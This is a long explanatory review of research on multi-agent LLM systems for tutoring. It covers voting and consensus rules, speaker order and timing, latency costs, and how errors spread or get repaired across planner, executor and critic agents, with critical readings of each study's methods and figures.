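At each turn, each of the four agents writes a proposal. The system removes the authors' names, and each agent lists one strength and one weakness of every proposal. The agents then take an initial vote, which the system records but does not act on. Next, each agent revises its proposal, borrowing at most one idea from the others. A second vote decides which proposal the learner sees.

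If the second vote is tied, the agents criticise the tied proposals and vote again. If the tie persists, the voting system falls back on a fixed priority order: scaffolding, misconception, motivation, metacognition. The system also needs a lot of computation, with at least 20 model calls per reply, including four for the initial vote.

Qiu and Gill compared four voting rules:

- **Plurality:** each agent votes for one proposal.
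- **Ranked:** each agent ranks the proposals, which receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.
- **Cumulative:** each agent divides 25 points among the proposals as it likes.
- **Approval:** each agent marks every proposal it finds acceptable.

In each case, the proposal with the highest total wins. The rules can produce different winners even when no voter's opinion changes. In this invented example, four voters consider four replies to the learner who wrote two fifths: correct the method, give a hint, praise the attempt, or ask how the learner got the answer. The points are for cumulative voting. Under approval voting, each voter approves its top two choices.

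| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct (9 points) | Praise (8) | Hint (7) | Ask (1) |
| 2 | Correct (9) | Hint (8) | Ask (7) | Praise (1) |
| 3 | Hint (9) | Praise (8) | Ask (7) | Correct (1) |
| 4 | Ask (22) | Praise (2) | Hint (1) | Correct (0) |

Each rule produces a different winner:

| Rule | Correct | Hint | Praise | Ask | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
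| Plurality | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| Ranked | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | Hint |
| Cumulative | 19 | 25 | 19 | 37 | Ask |
| Approval | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Praise |

Plurality voting ignores the two last-place rankings for correction. Ranked voting favours the hint, which nobody puts last, and approval voting favours praise, which three voters accept although none puts it first. Under cumulative voting, one voter with a strong preference outweighs the other three. This result makes sense only if all the agents use the points in the same way.

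### How deliberation changed the winner

Qiu and Gill ran 1,200 interactions using 20 science questions and 20 programming tasks. Six simulated learners worked on each question or task under five conditions: the four voting rules and a single tutor. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the learners from profiles that set their knowledge, confidence, persistence, sensitivity to frustration and readiness to ask for help. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the lesson ended when the score reached 0.75 or after three tutoring turns. Programming tasks also required working code.

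The researchers measured the vote shift between the initial and final ballots as ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ and qᵢ are proposal i's shares of the initial and final votes. The shift ranges from 0, when every proposal keeps its share, to 1, when all the support moves to proposals that initially had none.

In their published example, a novice with little confidence has to name the term for height above or below sea level and offers both "altitude" and "elevation". The agents use cumulative voting to divide 100 points among their replies. They first give 28 to scaffolding, 34 to misconception, 7 to motivation and 31 to metacognition. After criticism and revision, the totals are 24, 25, 16 and 35. A net 13 of the 100 points have moved, so the vote shift is 0.13. Because the misconception agent initially led by only three points, this was enough to replace its reply with the metacognitive agent's.

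The revisions changed the content of the replies as well as the wording. The motivation agent first told the learner that both words were correct. After criticism, it added that "elevation" was the precise term for sea level, and its points more than doubled. The winning reply asked what had made the learner think of the two words and did not say which was better. Yet according to the learner's profile, such a student "benefits from explicit reassurance and step-by-step scaffolding", the specialities of two losing agents.

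Across all the tutoring turns, the four rules gave these results:

| Rule | Vote shift | Winner changed | Change expected if votes were unrelated | Fallback used | Wins: scaffolding / misconception / motivation / metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.41 | 70% | 71% | 10% | 61 / 42 / 30 / 89 |
| Ranked | 0.20 | 59% | 72% | 5% | 77 / 70 / 33 / 43 |
| Cumulative | 0.08 | 56% | 67% | 3% | 54 / 42 / 27 / 113 |
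| Approval | 0.36 | 64% | 74% | 14% | 69 / 56 / 39 / 70 |

The size of the vote shifts depends partly on the ballot format. With plurality, one agent changing its mind moves a quarter of the total vote, whereas an agent with 25 points can move just one or two of them. The shift was smallest under cumulative voting, but the winner still changed in 56% of turns, so the leading proposals must often have been close.

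Qiu and Gill conclude from the changes in winner that deliberation shapes the decision, but their study lacks a control, such as a second vote on the unrevised proposals. Some winners would change without any deliberation, because language models vary in their answers and the system shuffles the order of the proposals.

The fourth column, calculated here from the published wins, shows how large this effect could be. It assumes that each role leads the initial vote as often as it wins the final one, but that the two results are otherwise unrelated. The probability that two such votes have the same winner is the sum of the squared shares of wins, which is 29% for plurality. The winner would then change 71% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Under the other rules, the initial vote predicted the final winner somewhat better than chance. The high rates of change could mean that deliberation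 matters a great deal or that the votes are noisy, and distinguishing these explanations would require the missing control.

The motivation agent won least often under every rule, with 129 of 915 turns (14%). The metacognitive agent's share ranged from 19% with ranked voting to 48% with cumulative voting. A developer's choice of rule, even if made as a technical detail, would therefore also affect how often learners have to explain their thinking.

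Under approval voting, which looks the most even-handed, the fallback order still settled 14% of decisions, or about 33 turns. Those turns may account for up to half of the scaffolding agent's 69 wins. The metacognitive agent comes last in the order and loses every tie settled that way, so all 70 of its wins came from votes. Qiu and Gill acknowledge that another order would redistribute the wins, but they did not test one.

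### Small differences in learners' scores

In 710 of the 1,200 interactions, the learner's first answer was good enough and no tutoring followed. The remaining 490 lessons averaged 2.4 rounds. The table shows how much the scores changed in about 60 science lessons and 38 programming lessons per condition.

| Tutor | Science answers | Programming explanations | Code passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
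| Single tutor | −0.04 | +0.14 | +29 points |
| Plurality | +0.06 | +0.14 | +28 points |
| Ranked | +0.04 | +0.21 | +30 points |
| Cumulative | +0.04 | +0.18 | +27 points |
| Approval | +0.10 | +0.13 | +22 points |

Approval voting did best on science and worst on programming. All four rules beat the single tutor on science, but the single tutor beat three of them on working code. With 38 lessons, each working program adds 2.6 percentage points, so most differences in the last column amount to one or two lessons. Qiu and Gill present the outcomes as descriptive, and the results do not justify preferring one voting rule for teaching.

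The comparison with the single tutor has other weaknesses. The single tutor wrote its reply in one call, without the criticism and revision that the four agents used. If it had revised its draft several times, it might have closed the gap in science. The appendix also calls it a "general-purpose" tutor in one place and a "scaffolding" tutor in another, and a scaffolding tutor would be a narrower baseline.

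The rules seemed to suit different learners, but each combination of learner, rule and subject had only 20 interactions. The success rate in programming of the learner who constantly sought hints varied by 25 percentage points across the conditions, or five interactions out of 20. The overconfident learner succeeded in 75% of science interactions whichever rule the agents used.

### Who the voters and learners really were

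The agents write their proposals in role, but their voting instructions omit the role and begin "You are an impartial educational assessor". The instructions refer to an evaluation criterion in a separate message, which the paper's appendix does not include. All four voters are the same model with the same instructions, so the vote is closer to asking one judge four times than to a negotiation between a corrector and an encourager.

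This design makes sense because, if all four agents voted for their own proposals, every plurality vote would be a four-way tie settled by the fallback order. But it moves the conflict between correction and encouragement into the evaluation criterion, so a teacher who wanted to know why praise so rarely won would need to see that criterion as well as the votes. The four voters' errors are also likely to be correlated.

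The simulated learners are another weakness. The model had instructions to show no more ability than an eighth grader, and two of the six profiles describe beginners, but the learners solved about two thirds of the programming tasks before any tutoring. This suggests that the model often used its own skill instead of keeping to the role.

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, took online chats between tutors and middle-school pupils working on mathematics problems, asked models to write the pupil's next message, and compared it with the real one. GPT-4.1, when only told to act like a student, made the same kind of move as the pupil, such as giving an answer, 50% of the time. Where the pupil had made an error, it made the same error only 2% of the time. Small models trained on real chats matched up to 68% of the moves and 8% of the errors. A misconception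 agent that works well on a student simulated by prompting alone may therefore be handling errors that real pupils seldom make.

Qiu and Gill argue that studying how voting rules affect coordination requires learners who vary systematically, but that the learners need not be realistic. This is reasonable for the fallback rates and the stability of the votes. It is less convincing for the number of wins per role, because the learners' messages determine which proposals the agents write and how good those proposals look. The study also measures only correct answers as outcomes. A learner's profile can include frustration, but no outcome records whether the learner wanted to continue.

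### Voting compared with consensus

Agents can also talk until enough of them accept the same answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared three consensus rules, which required a majority, two thirds or all of the agents to agree, with the four voting rules that Qiu and Gill later used. They kept the rest of the set-up the same. Each discussion had three agents with different expert personas, all running on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

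Consensus did better than voting on three tests of knowledge, by 1.3 to 4.9 percentage points. Voting did better on three tests of reasoning, by an average of 13.2 points. Its lead was 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

Voting's lead on the mysteries disappeared with the larger Llama 3 70B, where consensus scored 60.9% and voting 59.6%. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the small model had failed to follow the prompt in the consensus condition, which means that much of the earlier gap had little to do with how agents make decisions. Voting still led on reading comprehension, by 69.9 to 56.4.

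Approval voting often produced ties here too. On one knowledge test, 59% of discussions ended without a decision because the agents tended to approve everything. Plurality voting produced a winner on the first vote in 99% of cases. When a vote failed, the system used the first agent's answer, so it again decided by priority. Kaesberg and colleagues left approval voting out of their averages for this reason.

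These voters kept their personas when they voted, unlike those in the tutoring study. Still, the researchers found that agents often just improved the first agent's answer instead of contributing their own expertise. Making every agent write a draft before reading the others' raised accuracy on one reasoning test by 3.3 points. Qiu and Gill's agents also draft independently, so their design avoids some of this early agreement.

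The choice between voting and consensus also depends on the model. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on a task where agents had to decide whether legal articles supported a statement. Consensus beat voting by more than three points with two models of about 30 billion parameters, but voting won by two to four points with two models of 8 billion. For the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, both methods did worse than a single call. Longer discussions tended to lower accuracy, as they had for Kaesberg and colleagues.

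All these tests have right answers, so they cannot show whether voting or consensus would produce better tutoring replies. Their findings about procedure apply more easily to tutoring: approval voting produces many ties, extra rounds can make answers worse, and a system needs a rule for when the agents fail to agree.

### Negotiation between students, parents and teachers

*Multi-Stakeholder Alignment in LLM-Powered Collaborative AI Systems* (Uchoa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Advisory Governance Layer to sit on top of an existing tutoring system. Separate agents would represent the student, parents, teacher, institution and regulator, whose priorities conflict. Each agent would check proposed lessons against its own private rules and vote to approve, reject or approve with conditions.

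A negotiation agent would combine the votes using a rule the school chooses, such as a hierarchy, a weighted vote or consensus. It would receive the votes but not the private rules behind them. An audit agent would record the votes and the outcome. The tutoring system would still make the final decision and could ignore the advice.

In the paper's example, a 14- or 15-year-old from a low-income family struggles with abstract mathematics but does well with practical work. The system proposes three ways to teach geometry: through proofs, construction trades or art. The student and teacher agents support the construction lesson. The parent agent objects that it could steer the student away from academic work, and the regulator agent rejects it for the same reason. Because the school has put regulators at the top of its hierarchy, the negotiation agent recommends art. If each agent had an equal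 vote, the construction lesson would have tied two to two.

Uchoa and colleagues wrote this outcome to illustrate the design. They had not built a prototype or run a simulation, and they state that their claims about the design's effectiveness are untested. The design also trades some traceability for privacy. The record would show that the regulator agent rejected the lesson, but the vote would include only a coded reference to the reason.

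*Orchestrated Pedagogical Agents for Efficient Language Learning*, by Wijerathne, Hsu and colleagues, presents OPA, a design from Kyoto University for people learning English. OPA avoids negotiation by choosing a specialist before any agent writes a proposal. At each turn, an orchestrator considers the task, the learner's estimated ability and signs of difficulty such as repeated errors or long pauses. It then selects a specialist, the amount of help and what the learner must do next.

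OPA starts with a minimal hint and asks the learner to explain or rewrite something. If the errors continue, it assigns a short exercise, usually three to five items, and then returns to the original task with less support. The discouraged learner would get whichever kind of help the orchestrator's policy favoured, and the trace would contain no rejected proposal showing the alternative.

Evidence for OPA is not yet available. Wijerathne and colleagues plan a four-week randomised trial with up to 180 learners, who will use OPA, a single general tutor or a set of specialist chatbots from which they choose for themselves. A delayed test will measure how much the learners remember, which the simulated lessons did not measure.

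## Experiments on order and timing: which agent speaks, and when

OPA picks one specialist for each turn, so its agents never have to share a reply. Designers who stagger agents must decide which agent goes next, whether an agent should speak at all, and how long it should wait. Most experiments on these decisions have used games, group chats and reasoning tests rather than teaching.

For the learner who wrote two fifths, the order of praise and correction changes what the praise means. With praise first, the reply might be, "You set the sum out clearly. But adding the tops and bottoms separately doesn't work." The praise reads like a preface to bad news. With the correction first, it might be, "Two fifths is less than the half you started with, so the method can't be right. You set the sum out clearly, so only one step needs to change." Here the learner can see from the praise how little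 is left to fix.

If the system delays the praise by a turn, the motivational agent may have something better to praise, such as a common denominator the learner found alone. But a learner who gives up after the correction will never read the praise.

### Rules for choosing the next speaker

In AutoGen's group chats, a model chooses which role should speak next based on who has spoken and what they wrote, whereas a fixed order doesn't take into account what the agents have just written.

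In *Werewolf Arena* (2024), Bailis and colleagues objected that choosing speakers centrally gives the agents no control over when they speak. Their agents play Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them through discussion. Each agent bids for the next turn according to how much it wants to speak, and the highest bidder speaks.

Nonomura and Mori (2024), in *Who Speaks Next?*, added a rule from the study of human conversation. A question obliges the person addressed to reply, and to reply to that question. Their system, in which four agents play a murder mystery game, works as follows:

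1. Each agent privately writes down a thought, chooses to speak or listen, and rates the importance of its contribution from 0 to 9.
2. If the last message put a question or request to a particular agent, that agent goes next and has to respond to it.
3. Otherwise, the turn goes to the agent with the highest rating among those that chose to speak.
4. If every agent chose to listen, the previous speaker continues.

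Nonomura and Mori compared this system with ratings alone and with a random order that gave every agent equal turns. They generated 50 ten-turn conversations with each method. With ratings alone, one agent could dominate the conversation. In a published example, the same character spoke five times in a row and later asked the same question twice.

GPT-4 counted the messages that disrupted each conversation, for instance by ignoring a question. The counts ranged from one to eight under both simpler methods but clustered around one with the question-and-answer rule. Some of this improvement follows directly from the rule, which requires an answer, because the count penalises missing answers. Scores for the information and reasoning that emerged also rose from around 4 to around 8, but Nonomura and Mori assigned those scores themselves and used a single game scenario.

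In the tutoring system, this rule would send "Is two fifths wrong?" to the tutor agent, even if the motivational agent gave itself a high rating for speaking next. "Fractions are hopeless" contains no question or request, so the agents' own ratings would decide which one answered.

### What going first changes

Order also matters when agents read each other's drafts before the user sees anything. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested this in *When Order Matters* with teams of three agents, two using a weaker model and one a stronger model. For each multiple-choice question, the agents answered in turn over four rounds, reading everything written so far, and the majority answer in the last round became the team's answer. The researchers changed only whether the stronger agent spoke first or last, across ten pairings of models and 798 questions.

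The experiment measured influence using the questions on which the two sides had disagreed when asked separately and the debate had settled on one side's answer. The stronger agent's answer won 79.8% of these disputes when that agent spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The team's accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%, and in both orders was higher than that of the stronger model working alone (62.3%).

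A prompt could offset part of the effect. When Xu and colleagues told the stronger agent to be less agreeable, it won 68.4% of disputes when speaking last, and accuracy rose to 68.1%. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by about five points. Developers who prompt a tutor agent to be pleasant may therefore make it quicker to drop a correction that another agent disputes.

Speaking order makes little difference in some debates. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents starting from opposite positions argued over whether a text was relevant to a search query. Swapping the order left 654 of 676 verdicts unchanged. Of the 22 that changed, 14 favoured the side that spoke second and eight the side that spoke first, so there was no sign of a first-speaker advantage. The comparison covers only debates that ended in consensus, and order could matter more in the others.

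The position of a text in the prompt can also affect accuracy, even when agents write at the same time. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had agents answer independently and then read one another's answers in a set sequence. Putting the correct answers last raised accuracy by 22.8 points for a small Qwen model on two reasoning tasks, and by three to four points for GPT-4o mini. In practice, the correct answers aren't known in advance, so the researchers also tried putting the answer with the most agreement last. This raised accuracy on logical deduction by 8.8 points for the small model and by two points for GPT-4o mini.

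Xu and colleagues changed what the later agents had read before they wrote, whereas Zhang and colleagues only rearranged finished answers. Early speakers can therefore have more influence in one experiment and later texts more in the other without the findings conflicting. A pipeline can have both effects. The tutor agent's draft might shape the motivational agent's, and a merging step might then give extra weight to whichever draft comes last in its prompt. Shuffling the drafts before the merge would keep that extra weight from always going to the same agent.

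### Answering together or in turn

When agents answer simultaneously, none of them can influence another's first draft. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 47% of debate systems work this way, although it makes the answers harder to merge.

A program can call two agents one after the other without letting either react to the other's message while writing its own. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the program calls the first agent, withholds its message until the second has written one, and then shows each agent the other's message.

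*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared the two arrangements on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, in which the models had to decide who was to blame. These dilemmas have no answer key, so they are closer than a mathematics test to the choice between praise and correction. Each debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

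When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Claude changed its verdict in 28% and Gemini in 41%. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 conformed the most. Each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied its odds of choosing that verdict by about nine, compared with five for Gemini and almost no change for Claude.

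In the first round, Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66% of dilemmas when neither could see the other's verdict. When Claude went first, they agreed on nearly 90%, so much of that consensus came from GPT-4.1 following Claude. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed on only about 40%, which suggests that Claude sometimes moved away from a verdict it had just read. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, and newer models have replaced all three models. Still, the results show that a model that resists changing its verdict under one arrangement can readily adopt another model's verdict under a different one, so developers need to test agents in the order in which they will run.

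The choice also affects how agents behave after their first drafts. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) compared debates that differed in which earlier messages agents could see and in what order they spoke. It found a trade-off between interaction and convergence. Agents that engage more with each other's messages do not necessarily agree sooner.

Taking turns helps when agents compete for something only one can have. *DPBench* (2026) uses the dining philosophers problem, in which five agents share resources and can block one another until none can act. When they acted one at a time, agents running on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never got stuck, but those on Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 60% of games and those on Grok 4.1 in 25%. Two helpers that both try to open the reply compete in a similar way, and letting only one act at a time resolves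 the conflict for most models, but not all.

The agent that speaks first may also reveal more private information. When agents negotiated meeting times in *CalBench* (2026), the first speaker lost more privacy than later speakers (4.71 against 3.78 on the benchmark's scale), because it often had to suggest or rule out times before seeing how much the others would reveal.

### Deciding whether to speak at all

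Choosing the next speaker assumes that an agent should speak. In *Time to Talk*, a 2025 system by Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky for the game Mafia, a scheduler first decides whether the agent should speak now, and a generator writes a message only if it should.

*Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) points out that both this scheduler and the bidding in Werewolf Arena choose a speaker before any candidate message exists. A motivational agent could be chosen and then have nothing useful to add. Inner Thoughts, a 2025 framework by Xingyu Bruce Liu and colleagues, reverses the order. A new message or a pause prompts an agent to retrieve relevant memories and form private thoughts. The agent then scores how strongly each thought deserves to be expressed at that moment, and normally speaks only if a score passes a threshold.

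Tanaka and colleagues adapted the framework to Werewolf. At each prompt, their agent forms one quick reaction and three considered thoughts, each scored from 1 to 5. It voices a considered thought only if the score is at least 4.0 when anyone may speak, or 4.3 when someone else is expected to answer. The agent always replies when addressed directly, and it sometimes voices a quick reaction at random to prevent long silences.

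Suppose the motivational agent generates a thought, "Many people mix up this step", and scores it at 4.1. That score would let it speak to the learner in a lull, but not interrupt while the tutor agent is waiting for the learner's answer.

The comparison system only determined whose turn it was, and spoke 30% of the time when anyone could speak. Ten people each watched six replayed games between AI players, three from each system. On seven-point scales, the adapted Inner Thoughts scored higher on all six measures, including 3.9 against 3.3 for timing, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four viewers found the comparison system more natural and human, three chose Inner Thoughts and three had no preference.

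Viewers most often complained that players using Inner Thoughts ignored direct questions. Tanaka and colleagues think the replies came too late because each prompt triggered five model calls, compared with two in the simpler system. Scoring thoughts also changed what the players said, so the study can't isolate the effect of timing.

### When to join a group chat

The best measurements of timing come from PITCH, a benchmark built from real conversations and presented in *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Groups of two to four people chatted online about research or planned a trip or event. Afterwards, they wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have added. For each message, group members marked the best turn to insert it and the range of acceptable turns, or said that it should not appear. The benchmark has 384 messages from 35 conversations among 89 people.

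The researchers then gave 15 models the same messages and asked them to choose when to send them. In the live version, a model saw the chat one turn at a time and answered yes or no to sending the message after each turn. It could not change a yes. In an easier version it could see five turns ahead, and in the easiest it read the whole transcript before choosing. People recruited online, who had not been in the chats, also did the live version.

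| Who chose, and how | Matched someone's best turn | Fell within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, full transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outside people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The rows for models average 28 configurations. The best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched someone's best turn in 32.8% of its live choices, ahead of the human average. The paper reports 192 human choices in one place and 331 in another, so the small gap between people and the average model is uncertain. The gap between live and full-transcript choices is much larger and appeared in every configuration.

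Mistimed live choices were usually too early. Models spoke before anyone's acceptable range had begun for 46.4% of messages, and after every range had ended for 1.0%. The outside people were early 39.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had another model classify the reasons that models gave for speaking. It found that 92.8% were about the message's relevance to the current turn, and that the models considered waiting in 0.14%.

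The live task itself also favours early answers. If a model has a 5% chance of wrongly answering yes at each turn, and the right moment comes at turn 26, the chance that it answers too early is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. A motivational agent that has to decide after every message whether to encourage the learner has the same problem. Asking it to name the event it is waiting for, such as a second failed attempt, might work better than repeatedly asking whether to speak now.

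PITCH measures how well a choice matches preferences that people formed with hindsight. Even the participants chose the same best turn for only 30% of messages. Because the chats were already over, nobody could react to an inserted message, so the results don't show whether a well-timed message would have improved the conversation.

### Interrupting too often or staying silent

Training can change how readily a model speaks, but reducing interruptions tends to make it miss more moments when it should speak. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 16,000 conversations, each involving two to six speakers and an AI assistant. The conversations yielded 216,799 examples, each with up to eight recent messages and a label for whether the assistant should speak or stay silent next. No people took part, so a silence counts as correct if the generating model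 wrote it into the script.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on these labels, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices and penalises bad ones. The table, calculated here from their published error rates, shows the results per 100 turns, about 14 of which call for a message.

| Version of the model | Spoke when it should | Interrupted | Missed its moment |
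|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | 63 | 2 |
| After training on labels | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11 | 20 | 3 |

Training on labels removed most of the interruptions but made the model miss half its opportunities to speak. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the missed opportunities, but it also caused so many interruptions that nearly two thirds of the model's messages were unwanted. The F1 score averaged over speaking and silence fell from 0.740 to 0.673.

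The model's reduced caution is more likely to come from the training batches than from the reward, which Nama and colleagues credit. Half of the examples in the batches were moments to speak, compared with one in seven in the full dataset. The reward included an extra penalty for interrupting, which should make a model quieter.

Which trained version is better depends on the agent's role. If a tutor agent misses a learner's wrong method, the learner goes on practising it, so developers might accept some interruptions from that agent. Encouragement every few messages soon sounds automatic, so the quieter version might suit a motivational agent better.

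### How long each extra agent takes

Agents also cause unintended delays for the learner. *Held While Waiting* (2026) recorded a median of 4.23 seconds per call across 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 in September 2026, with replies of widely varying length. At that speed, a tutor agent followed by a motivational agent that rewrites its text would take about 8.5 seconds. Five calls in a row, as in the Werewolf system, would take about 21 seconds.

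When agents run in parallel, the system still has to wait for the slowest. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) describes a tutor in which three agents work in parallel on video, code and guidance, and a fourth combines their outputs once all three have finished. If each of the three has probability F(x) of finishing within x seconds, and their delays are independent, the probability that all three finish in that time is F(x)³. For example, if each agent finishes within five seconds 90% of the time, all three do so only 73% of the time.

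*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports that replacing a single agent with several raised the average response time from 14.7 to 19.2 seconds. The number of model calls grew by 70%, but response time grew by only 31% because some agents ran concurrently. The cost per question doubled from about one cent to two.

Staggering the messages can hide some of this delay. If the system sends the correction first, the motivational agent can write its encouragement while the learner reads. The system must then check that the encouragement still fits, since the learner may have replied in the meantime.

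### Several helpers and one learner

PITCH places a single message in a finished chat, When2Speak trains a single assistant, and the agents in the murder mystery and Werewolf studies talk to one another. None of these experiments measures what happens when several agents help the same learner.

When agents share a learner, each can pass its own timing test while together they interrupt too often. Suppose the tutor and motivational agents each interrupt wrongly on 23% of the turns when they should stay silent, the rate for When2Speak's model after reinforcement learning. If their errors are independent, at least one of them interrupts on 41% of those turns. A limit on their combined messages would prevent this, but the system would then need an arbitration rule to decide which agent's messages to send.

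Waiting is also riskier in a lesson with one learner than in a group chat. A group chat continues whether or not the AI speaks, so the AI usually gets another chance to speak. In a lesson, the next turn depends on the learner, who may close the page before the AI gives a correction it postponed.

These experiments also don't show whether praise works better before a correction, after it or a turn later. To find out, researchers could give learners the same wording of praise and correction in each order, then compare their later answers on similar sums and how many carry on. A classroom study that varied the order of chatbots comes closer to this test than the games and group chats do.

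## Benchmark experiments: how errors spread, are repaired or are added between roles

When one agent works from another's output, it can correct a mistake, pass it on or add a new one. Researchers measure how often each happens by using tasks with known answers and grading the work after every step. This gives the rates of repair and harm used in the break-even formula for checkers.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

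*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) follows answers through a fixed sequence of three agents. A planner reads a multiple-choice question and proposes an answer. An executor reads the question and the planner's answer, then gives its own. A critic reads the question and both earlier answers, then gives the final answer. Despite their titles, all three agents answer the same question in turn.

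A blame rule then compares each answer with the correct one. If the final answer is right, no agent gets the blame. If it is wrong, the rule works as follows:

1. If the executor was right, the critic is responsible.
2. If the executor was wrong but the planner was right, the executor is responsible.
3. If both were wrong, the planner is responsible.

The rule also records any repair or harm. Suppose the question is one half plus one third, and the pipeline runs three times:

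| Planner | Executor | Critic | Repair or harm | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | Repair by the executor | None |
| 5/6 | 5/6 | 2/5 | Harm by the critic | Critic |
| 2/5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | None | Planner |

In the last run, the user receives one sixth, an error the executor introduced, but the rule assigns it to the planner. The rule compares answers only with the key, so it cannot distinguish an inherited error from a new one. The stored answers would show the difference, so a developer should read them along with the verdict.

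Barrak used 127 programming questions (PythonIO), 283 logic questions (LogiQA) and 263 questions from standardised exams (AGIEval). The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude (3.5 Sonnet in the paper's text, Sonnet 4 in its tables). Barrak ran each of eight line-ups in two versions. The simple version passed each agent's output straight to the next agent. The "accountable" version checked every output, passed it on in a consistent format and recorded each stage. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the simple version first.

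| Planner, executor, critic | Programming | Logic | Exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in all roles | 73 → 89 | 71 → 71 | 57 → 77 |
| Claude in all roles | 61 → 98 | 80 → 80 | 89 → 90 |
| Gemini in all roles | 99 → 99 | 81 → 85 | 92 → 94 |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 99 → 99 | 80 → 81 | 81 → 91 |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 64 → 97 | 79 → 80 | 89 → 87 |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 99 → 98 | 83 → 83 | 91 → 90 |
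| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 72 → 99 | 81 → 84 | 87 → 92 |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 72 → 98 | 79 → 82 | 91 → 92 |

The largest gain was 36 points, for Claude on programming. The average gain was 17 points on programming, four on exams and less than two on logic.

The paper's table gives 82.28% for the Gemini, Gemini and GPT-4o line-up on logic, but its text gives 85.51%. The higher figure is probably right, because it equals 242 of the 283 questions, while 82.28% does not correspond to a whole number of questions. With the higher score, this line-up would be the best on logic by one question.

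### What the structured handoff explains

Barrak concludes that accountability makes pipelines more accurate. But the accountable version both kept a record and changed the format of the handoffs, and writing down an answer does not by itself improve it. To separate the effects of the two changes, the experiment would need a third version with the new format and no record.

Much of the largest gain also appeared before any handoff. Claude working alone got 54% of the programming questions right. As planner in the accountable pipeline, where it also answered without help, it got 96% right, and the two later agents raised that only to 98%. GPT-4o went from 69% alone to 89% as planner, which was also the final score when it filled all three roles. The first call must have differed in some way, most likely in the prompt or in how the program read the answer. Choi and colleagues saw a similar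 effect when a fixed answer format reversed the ranking of voting and debate.

The exam questions provide better evidence that later agents helped. GPT-4o answered about 60% of them correctly as planner, and the full pipeline with GPT-4o in every role answered 77% correctly.

A strict format can also cause errors. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, had ten models plan before answering, either in free text or in the format that the software library CrewAI requires. With the required format, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 80% to 48% on 100 mathematics problems, and the model broke the format on 49 of them. Two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5 never broke it, and their accuracy fell by less than three points on any benchmark. GPT-4.1 lost 26 points on mathematics without breaking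 the format once, so format errors do not explain every loss.

The pipelines in Barrak's study also did little better than the best single model. The pipeline with Gemini in all three roles correctly answered three more exam questions and two more logic questions than Gemini alone, and the same number of programming questions. Barrak recommends using Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. That pipeline equalled Gemini alone on exams and programming and did slightly worse on logic. Barrak did not set out to beat the best single model, and argues that a pipeline is easier to inspect and debug.

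By Barrak's estimate, however, the accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models, and the median delay rose from about two seconds in light set-ups to between 20 and 25 seconds in heavy ones. Gemini alone took 11 to 15 seconds.

### Which models repaired errors, and which added them

The models' error rates as planners differed widely. Gemini was wrong on 1% of programming questions, 7% of exam questions and 15% of logic questions. Claude was wrong on 4%, 13% and 22%, and GPT-4o on 11%, 40% and 29%.

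Barrak infers that most failures of the pipeline start with the planner. Part of this result comes from the blame rule, which holds the planner responsible whenever all three agents are wrong, even though the executor and the critic had the full question and could have solved it.

The paper presents the repair and harm rates as combined over all experiments, but they fit the exam questions alone. Each rate is a share of all questions, including those where the agent had nothing to repair. Claude's repair rate as executor, 10.01%, equals 79 out of 789, and 789 is the number of exam questions in the three line-ups where Claude had that role.

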